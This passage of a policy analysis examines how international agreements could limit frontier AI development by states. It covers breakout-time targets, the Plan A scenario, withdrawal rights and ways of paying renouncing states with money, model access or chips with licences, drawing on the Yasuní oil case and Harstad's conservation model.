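The agreement specifies no payment for countries that join. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions where that is not enough. They accept that the United States would give up its lead and do not propose to compensate it. Other countries' promises would still be worth paying for, because they expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up with the frontier in a couple of years.

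### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before the Washington summit, is modeled on the one-year breakout target of the 2015 Iran agreement. It would choose a breakout time first and then set limits to achieve it. The forbidden capability is AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological attack. The permitted level would have to be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach the forbidden capability from there.

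The target is so long because the true breakout time might be much shorter than the estimate. If overseers aimed for three years and overestimated by a factor of three, they would still have a year to respond. The same error with a one-year target would leave them four months. The one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and is based on how slowly large institutions tend to act.

The argument for a low limit is that AI speeds up its own development. A strong AI model can write code and run experiments for the people building the next one. Iran's stockpile of partly enriched uranium, by contrast, gave it a head start on a bomb but did not make its centrifuges any faster.

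Suppose the forbidden capability is at 100 on some scale, and a team at level 60 advances one point a month. At a constant speed, the team would need 40 months to reach 100, or 20 months if it started from level 80. If its speed instead doubled with every 20 points, it would need about 22 months from level 60 and only seven from level 80. Raising the permitted level from 60 to 80 would then cut the breakout time by two thirds, compared with half at a constant speed. Nobody knows how much progress speeds up as capability rises, and two governments could easily assume different rates and disagree by a year or more about the breakout time from the same permitted model.

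Overseers would adjust the limits as circumstances changed. They could allow a stronger model if they also allowed fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, overseers could order developers to delete the strongest permitted model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. If someone published a model above the limit, overseers could reduce the number of chips that any organisation may hold.

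This would also keep the price in the worked bargain steady, because that price depends only on breakout time. But the proposal offers no compensation, which a state would want after developers deleted the models its hospitals and businesses used.

The proposal guesses that, at the current pace, AI will be able to improve itself without help in one to two years. A breakout time of two to three years would therefore require giving up some existing capability. The proposal leans towards deleting OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and the deletions could begin at once. But they could not set a determined team back further than the best models anyone can already download, which the proposal estimates are only six to eight months behind the leading models.

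### Plan A: more chips, but in places where they can be destroyed

*AI 2040*, the July 2026 AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A, accepts much more capacity. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

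*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the fullest short account of the plan's stages. Alexander contributed to the plan but speaks only for himself. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Gan's test of a pause used a simpler version, in which the frontier is frozen from the start.

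Computing power keeps growing throughout the plan, while the rules hold back new algorithms, because inspectors can guard a data centre more easily than an idea. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, estimates that if all research were public, about 38 per cent of the progress in AI capabilities would leak to secret projects in a form they could use. Strict secrecy would reduce that to 7 per cent, but outside experts could then see almost nothing of what the companies were doing.

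The new chips would make a collapse of the agreement very dangerous. Plan A would therefore put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there against the other, but each could destroy its own as it left the agreement. Each would then fall back on a reserve of chips, agreed in advance and roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal.

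| Stage of Plan A | What each country keeps | What this means for a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s: the deal begins | Its existing chips at audited sites, its engineers and its current models | An open breakout could start at once. A secret one would have only the hidden chips. |
| Early 2030s: the ceiling rises | The same, plus stronger models and many new chips abroad | An open breakout gets faster unless the new chips are destroyed. |
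| Mid-2030s: the pause | Models at the level of the most gifted humans, and even more chips | An open breakout is probably at its fastest. |
| After a collapse | The reserve of chips, and whatever models and methods survive | Slower than during the pause, but probably faster than at the start. |

The reserve restores the old number of chips, but not the old breakout time. Suppose a country starts with 10 units of computing power and adds 90 during the deal. Destroying the 90 makes any training run ten times as long. But if algorithms have meanwhile cut the computing needed to a tenth, the original chips can finish in one month a run that would once have taken them ten. Under the shared ceiling, the United States would also have lost its lead in models, and a larger reserve of chips might not restore it.

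The plan's estimates for secret breakouts are more reassuring. Alexander reports that auditors should be able to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach AI that rapidly improves itself. According to the underlying estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them later.

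That is more than 90,000 times the 16-chip limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in ten days. The decade of safety therefore depends on the dangerous capability needing vastly more computing than today's models, and on algorithms improving slowly. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the Plan A team gives around a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would surpass the best human experts before 2040 without being detected.

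Plan A would give China enforced parity in AI, where it is now behind. Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI on its own. Scher and colleagues expect a third country to catch up within a couple of years, so they would presumably offer it more to renounce frontier AI.

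### The right to leave

The legal right to leave an agreement is valuable to a state even if it never leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose have a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. Before then, a state could withdraw only because of extraordinary events and with four months' notice.

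The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to resume by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short compared with the notice periods in other treaties, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice.

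In the worked bargain, a state with a breakout time of 26 months keeps an option worth 46, or 37 if the state discounts it to 80 per cent because using it would break a promise. If the state can leave lawfully, it waits out a four-month notice period and then needs 26 more months, which makes the option worth 41. The exit right is worth about 4 to the state and lowers its floor price from 63 to 59. A longer notice period makes the right worth less, and if the period exceeds about seven months, the state would do better to break the agreement than to leave lawfully.

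With notice, the payers learn of the restart before it begins, without having to detect it, and can use all of the notice period and the breakout time to respond. However, Finke chose the four months to protect a member that leaves, rather than the members that stay. A departing state that already has chips in working data centres does not need to build anything. If its breakout time was less than a month and the others took five months to respond, the notice would be too short.

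Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. That would protect the payers better, but the renouncing state would want to be paid for giving up the right to withdraw. The end date poses a similar problem, because developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last year preparing to restart. Breakout time may therefore be shortest just as the agreement expires.

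### Too strict or too lenient

Plan A expresses doubt that a strict halt could last. It estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a 30-year halt would have about a one-in-eight chance of surviving intact. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that an early halt might waste the time it gained, because safety research on weak models may not apply to later, stronger ones.

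Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait for a better moment may act too late. They agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but think it might not be long enough. Governments could end their proposed agreement early if they decided it was safe to do so, but might find it hard to extend a five-year pause by another twenty years.

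Strict limits also make cheating more rewarding. A government that hid 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of data centres, but perhaps a great deal if everyone else had given theirs up. But the hidden chips would also be easier to find under strict limits. The middle estimate for China's hidden chips implies a world total of about 300 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 would be one chip in 3,000. If the world had only 3 million, they would be one in 30.

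Critics of Plan A object to the data centres abroad. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. The plan's defence is that the alternatives are worse, because if the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or one might succeed in keeping its own. This is a fair answer about where to put the chips, but it does not explain why Canada would agree or what it would want in return.

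Another objection is that Plan A lets researchers publish their methods. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that somebody would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres no longer mattered. He wanted to make sharing such discoveries a serious crime, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories. The plan's defenders answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both governments would also still know the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy might therefore increase the two parties' latency instead of reducing it.

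One person who worked on the scenario prefers a compromise in which algorithms keep improving but governments tightly restrict the supply of chips. He thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. There would also be fewer chips to destroy in a collapse, so there would be less need for data centres in Mongolia.

There may be no version of the deal that both China and the United States would accept. Some critics in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind and the United States to insist on staying ahead. In that case, no breakout time would satisfy both countries unless one offered the other something else of great value. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to sign them.

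| Proposal | Capacity kept | Implied breakout time | Benefits offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Existing models and monitored chips, plus unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | About five years for one unmonitored cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP; not specified for monitored chips | Security and access to AI infrastructure; amounts not specified |
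| Breakout-time proposal (September 2026) | Whatever models and chips are consistent with the target; exact limits not specified | Two to three years as estimated, so that the true figure is at least one | Not specified |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Audited chips, increasingly strong models, and an agreed reserve if the deal collapses | More than ten years in secret; not specified for an open breakout | For China, an enforced tie; for other countries, data centres, access to models and a share of AI wealth, with amounts not specified |
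| Exit terms (Finke) | The right to leave in extraordinary circumstances, under a limit on training whose size is not specified | Not specified; four months' notice before a lawful restart | Not specified |

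## Which benefits to pay with: money, model access or chips

Plan A and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would both reward other countries with some form of AI infrastructure. A reward of that kind can undo the restraint it pays for. The renouncing state in the earlier example kept 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about four years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the payers give it 90,000 more, in a new data centre on its own soil. At 40 per cent utilisation, all 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second:

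5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Payers who need five months to respond would then have no response window. The gift would cost $2.8 billion at about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for a 16-chip cluster. It would shorten the state's breakout time by slightly more than shipping 50,000 chips abroad had lengthened it.

### Resources, access and financial proceeds

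*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things countries with frontier AI could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. The paper is mainly about poorer countries, but it also suggests that a credible promise of benefits could persuade a state to invest less in its own AI and stay out of a race.

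Building frontier AI takes chips, skilled people, data and training methods. Dennis and colleagues point out that each of these is worth little without the others, so a country with no AI engineers would gain little from 90,000 chips. A renouncing state already has the engineers, so chips are unusually valuable to it and also add unusually large amounts of breakout capacity. Training courses and unpublished methods add breakout capacity too, and nobody can take them back.

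Rented computing is safer for the payers. If they kept the 90,000 chips in their own data centres and the state used them for a forbidden run, it would complete about a fifth of the run in a month. If the payers then cut it off, the state would need another three years to finish on its own 10,000 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends remote access over direct sales to small buyers because governments can keep track of a few large data centres more easily than many small ones. Data centre owners can also monitor how customers use the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

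Access to finished models gives the state much of AI's civilian benefit without the cost of development. If the models run abroad, the provider can limit what users do and end the service at any time. The state's breakout capacity still rises a little, because its engineers can use the models to write code or train their own model on the answers. Handing over a model's weights is a much larger step, since the state could then run and modify the model indefinitely.

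Model access counts as payment only if the state could not have had it anyway. In January 2025 the leading chatbots were already available in most countries, and Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI's benefits may be redundant where markets spread them anyway. A state that can already buy access at the normal price gains only from a discount or a guarantee of continued service.

Money is the most flexible benefit, so a recipient may prefer it to goods of the same value. It adds no breakout capacity until the state spends it on chips or engineers, and export controls can make chips hard to buy. But the payers cannot take back money the state has already spent. The state also has reason to doubt that later instalments will arrive, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid in 2023.

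Among the financial options, a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad would suit a renouncing state particularly well. Dennis and colleagues discuss this idea as a multilateral "AI Growth Bond". The state would receive the most money when the AI development it gave up turned out to be valuable, which is also when it would be most tempted to restart.

In the first example, frontier AI had a 30 per cent chance of proving valuable, in which case a state that had kept its engineers and 10,000 chips could gain $30 billion by restarting. Deterring this with a fixed payment would cost the payers $30 billion whether or not AI proved valuable. A claim that paid $30 billion only if AI proved valuable, and that the state would forfeit by restarting, would deter it equally well at an average cost of $9 billion. Real shares would track the value of the state's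 option to restart less exactly, and the payers would need a way to cancel them after a breach.

| Benefit | Worth to the renouncing state | Latency added | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High, because it can buy anything | None until the state spends it on AI | The payers, but only future instalments |
| Shares in AI companies | High if AI proves valuable, low otherwise | As for money | Whoever holds the shares |
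| Models run abroad | High for civilian use, if not already on sale | Small | The provider, at once |
| Model weights | High, and lasting | Large if the model is near the frontier | Nobody |
| Computing rented abroad | High, because it is flexible | Large, but only while access lasts | The data centre's owner, at once |
| Chips at home | Highest for a state with engineers | Large | Nobody, unless the chips have working limits |
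| Training and methods | Depends on having chips | Lasting | Nobody |

Some proposals nevertheless use chips as the main reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Chips could work well as a reward for a country that wants them for its hospitals and has never had a frontier laboratory, but if a state has just closed its laboratory, the safeguards would have to prevent it from using the chips to reopen it.

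### Chips that the payers could disable

In principle, the payers could supply chips that stop working after a breach. The chips would have to report their location and how much training they had been used for, and shut down unless someone renewed their licence. They would have to keep doing this for years while held by a government with the skills and equipment to take them apart. Ansari rates how close engineers were, as of April 2026, to building each of these functions.

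| Mechanism | Use in a bargain | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Counting chips and looking for tampering | Usable now |
| Checking location by software | Detecting chips that have moved | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Limiting the size of a training run | Needs research and development |
| Licences and off-switches | Disabling chips after a breach | Needs research and development |
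| Restricting links between chips | Preventing large clusters | Speculative when built into the chip |
| Approval by several governments | Preventing one payer from abusing its control | Speculative, with no prototype |

Location checks are the most developed of the functions that involve the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). These checks would help against smuggling, but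 not against a state that trained a forbidden model in the data centre where the chips were supposed to be.

That would require licences that expire. One design would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. The 90,000 donated chips would then have the computing power of only 900, and the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would again take more than three and a half years.

Shorter chip licences protect the payers better because they make a breakout slower. If the state began a breakout the day after a 90-day renewal, it could finish about 60 per cent of the run before the chips slowed down, and the whole run would take about 19 months. With a 30-day licence, the run would take three years. With short licences, however, a missed renewal or a diplomatic quarrel could disrupt the state's hospitals within weeks.

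Ansari cites an estimate that building a counter into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting counters into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. A bargain might not have to wait for the second stage, since only the chips delivered under it would need counters. If work began now, the first deliveries might come between 2028 and 2030. Until then, payers who want to give a state computing power without much lasting latency will have to keep the chips abroad.

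The state would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for each chip, which would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then profit from a hidden weakness in its own part. They also propose taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. These inspections would not detect anything the state did after delivery.

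No chip is likely to resist a determined government forever. Ansari argues that tampering only needs to leave evidence, as it does with nuclear inspectors' seals. That is probably enough for a bargain if inspectors find the evidence while there is still time to respond. The political objection may be harder to overcome, because many states would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computing. Control of the switch could be divided among several governments, but that idea has not been worked out in detail.

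### Europe's reason to keep a fallback

Payers like to pay with access to models abroad because they can end it, but this also worries the recipient. Europe has not renounced frontier AI, but it relies heavily on American models, so its position resembles that of a state paid in access. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier. They cite an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a fully European set of digital technologies. Simply buying foreign AI would be cheaper, but would leave Europe with nothing if a supplier cut it off.

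Ward-Jackson and McBride propose "AI latency", the ability to build or adapt a good enough model quickly in a crisis. A group of willing countries would run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. They would share data and computing power, train people in every stage of building a model, and practise switching their public services between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access in critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this trigger to Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause.

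The value of such a fallback depends on how likely the state is to lose access. Suppose access is worth 40 a year and there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it. A state with no fallback would need three years to replace it and would lose 120, while a state with one would need six months and lose 20. The fallback therefore saves 100 each time access is cut off, or 5 a year on average. If it costs 3 a year to maintain, the state should insist on keeping it.

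If the payers could reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the fallback would be worth only 1 a year, and the state would do better to close it and save the 3 it costs. The payers could reduce the risk by contracting with several independent suppliers, or by leaving a copy of a model with a third country that would release it if access stopped. Releasing the copy would increase the state's latency, but only after the payers had broken their promise. Such guarantees do not always work. Iran, for example, refused to give up enrichment despite its Russian fuel contract.

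A renouncing state could ask for a trigger like Europe's that would let it lawfully resume development if it lost access. This would discourage the payers from using access for blackmail, because a cut-off would release the state from its promise. But a state could use a vague trigger, such as the "regulatory divergence" that Ward-Jackson and McBride include among their possible triggers, to leave whenever it liked. The payers would want a narrower test, such as the state losing most of its access for 30 days, with an exception for a model that its developer had withdrawn everywhere for safety reasons.

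Much of the capacity Europe would keep lies below the frontier, so it might be compatible with renunciation. But people who adapt open-weight models every day would also be useful in a breakout. Ward-Jackson and McBride see the programme's productivity in normal times as an advantage, and payers would have to decide how much of it they could tolerate.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

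In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground under part of the Yasuní national park, in the Amazon rainforest, in return for $3.6 billion over 13 years. That was about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Contributors would pay into a trust fund run by the United Nations and receive certificates, which Ecuador promised to repay if it ever drilled there.

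By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the target, although governments and others had pledged more. Correa abandoned the plan that month, and production began three years later.

The certificates addressed contributors' fear that Ecuador would take the money and drill anyway, but they gave nobody a reason to pay promptly. While Ecuador waited for money, the oil stayed in the ground, so each government could enjoy the benefit and hope that others would pay for it. Contributors may also have held back because they doubted that a later Ecuadorian government would repay them.

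Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, models why a buyer might wait to pay. The owner of a forest can cut it down, and a buyer can pay to preserve it. An owner who expected payment next year would leave the trees standing, so the buyer would have no need to pay yet. But if the owner expected never to be paid, it would cut them down, so the buyer ought to pay immediately. Since neither expectation can last, the only stable outcome is that each year there is some chance the buyer pays and some chance the owner cuts.

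Let C be the value of cutting to the owner, E the buyer's loss if the forest goes, P the price, and δ the value today of receiving 1 next year. If protecting the forest costs the buyer nothing, and P is above C/δ, then:

chance that the buyer pays each year = C(1 − δ)/[δ(P − C)]

chance that the owner cuts each year if unpaid = P(1 − δ)/(E − δP)

The worked bargain over complete dismantlement had an option worth 100 to the renouncing state and restraint worth 150 to the payers. With δ at 0.95, Harstad's formulas give these results:

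| Price | Payers buy in a given year | State develops AI in a given year if unpaid | Chance that the payers buy in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 53% | 12% | 90% |
| 125 | 21% | 20% | 57% |
| 140 | 13% | 41% | 27% |

At a price of 125, the bargain fails 43 per cent of the time even though both sides would gain 25 from it. A higher price makes the payers slower to buy, so the state can expect about 105 at any of these prices. It could raise that amount by making its option more valuable, for example by enlarging its laboratory before talks began. If the payers delay, the programme they want to stop may therefore grow.

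Owners sometimes carry out the threat. A conservation group agreed to pay villagers in the Solomon Islands 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars to protect dolphins. Harstad reports that the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins after receiving little of the money.

The delay occurs only if the buyer can avoid negotiating. If the buyer had to meet the owner, they would agree at once. A summit with a fixed date might therefore help more than an open offer like Ecuador's, especially if the payers had already agreed how to split the bill.

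### Lump sums, annual payments and repayment on breach

In the worked bargain, the price halfway between floor and ceiling at a breakout time of 26 months is 95. The state could receive this amount in several ways. The table shows what it would forfeit by restarting at different times, assuming a ten-year agreement and 5 per cent interest.

| Arrangement | Just after signing | After five years | After nine years |
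|---|---|---|---|
| 95 at signing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.3 at the end of each year | 95 | 53 | 12 |
| 95 at signing, repayable on breach without interest | 95 if it repays | 95 if it repays | 95 if it repays |
| 95 deposited abroad and released with interest after ten years | 95 | 121 | 147 |

Paying annually rather than in a lump sum helps deter a breakout, because the payers can stop paying if the state breaks the agreement. This deterrent weakens as fewer payments remain, and by then better algorithms may have made a breakout much faster. Extending the agreement before the last few payments would restore some of the deterrent.

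Repayment certificates protect both sides only if the state is willing to repay, and a government that has just broken one promise may well break another. Repayment without interest also lets the state profit. If it invested the 95 for ten years and then returned it, it would keep about 60 in interest. Charging interest would remove that gain.

A deposit in a third country does not depend on the state's willingness to repay, and it becomes a stronger deterrent over time, but the state receives nothing for ten years. If the state drew the interest each year, it would have 4.75 to spend and the deposit would stay at 95. This is close to paying the state each year for its restraint, with the payments secured in advance.

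Norway's agreement with Guyana pays for results in limiting forest loss. According to Harstad, it offers $5 per ton of carbon dioxide and counts 100 tons per hectare, so Guyana earns $500 for each hectare that forest loss falls below an agreed baseline. An AI agreement could similarly pay a state each year after inspectors confirmed its breakout time, and pay less if that time had shortened.

### How much to pay at the start

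Harstad also compares leasing conservation with buying it. A buyer who owns a distant forest has to protect it from illegal logging, often at greater expense than the original owner would, and the country may later take it back. Leasing is therefore better when protection is expensive for the buyer and the value of cutting is high. The 2013 paper adds a third condition, that the value of conservation is low, because leasing leaves the parties in an unreliable market year after year. The abstract of the published version, Harstad (2016), mentions only the first two conditions.

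Chips and engineers that stay in the state's own country are expensive for payers to guard, so payers should pay the state over time, for as long as it keeps its restraint. If the chips are instead destroyed or moved safely abroad, little remains to guard, but the state also has little to withhold if payments stop. It should therefore receive more of its money at the start, or as each batch of chips leaves.

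We can use the earlier numbers to estimate how large each part should be. Suppose the payers hold back an amount equal to the value of the state's remaining option, to be paid later, and pay the rest of an equally divided price at the start.

| Breakout time (months) | Value given up | Value kept | Price | Held back | Paid at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| 26 | 54 | 46 | 95 | 46 | 49 |
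| 60 | 83 | 17 | 117 | 17 | 100 |
| Complete dismantlement | 100 | 0 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

The value of the breakout capacity a state keeps is an average. If frontier AI turned out to be very valuable, a restart would bring the state more than that. The part of the payment that is held back should therefore rise with the success of AI, as dividends would. If it is a fixed sum, the payers would have to hold back more.

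With a breakout time of 26 months, the state's first payment would be 5 less than the 54 it gives up, so it would have to trust the payers for the rest or find a guarantor. At 60 months, the first payment would more than cover its loss. At 12 months, restarting would be worth more to the state than the entire price, so withholding the price would not be enough. The payers would need another penalty, such as cutting off model access that the state had come to rely on, or would have to buy a longer breakout time.
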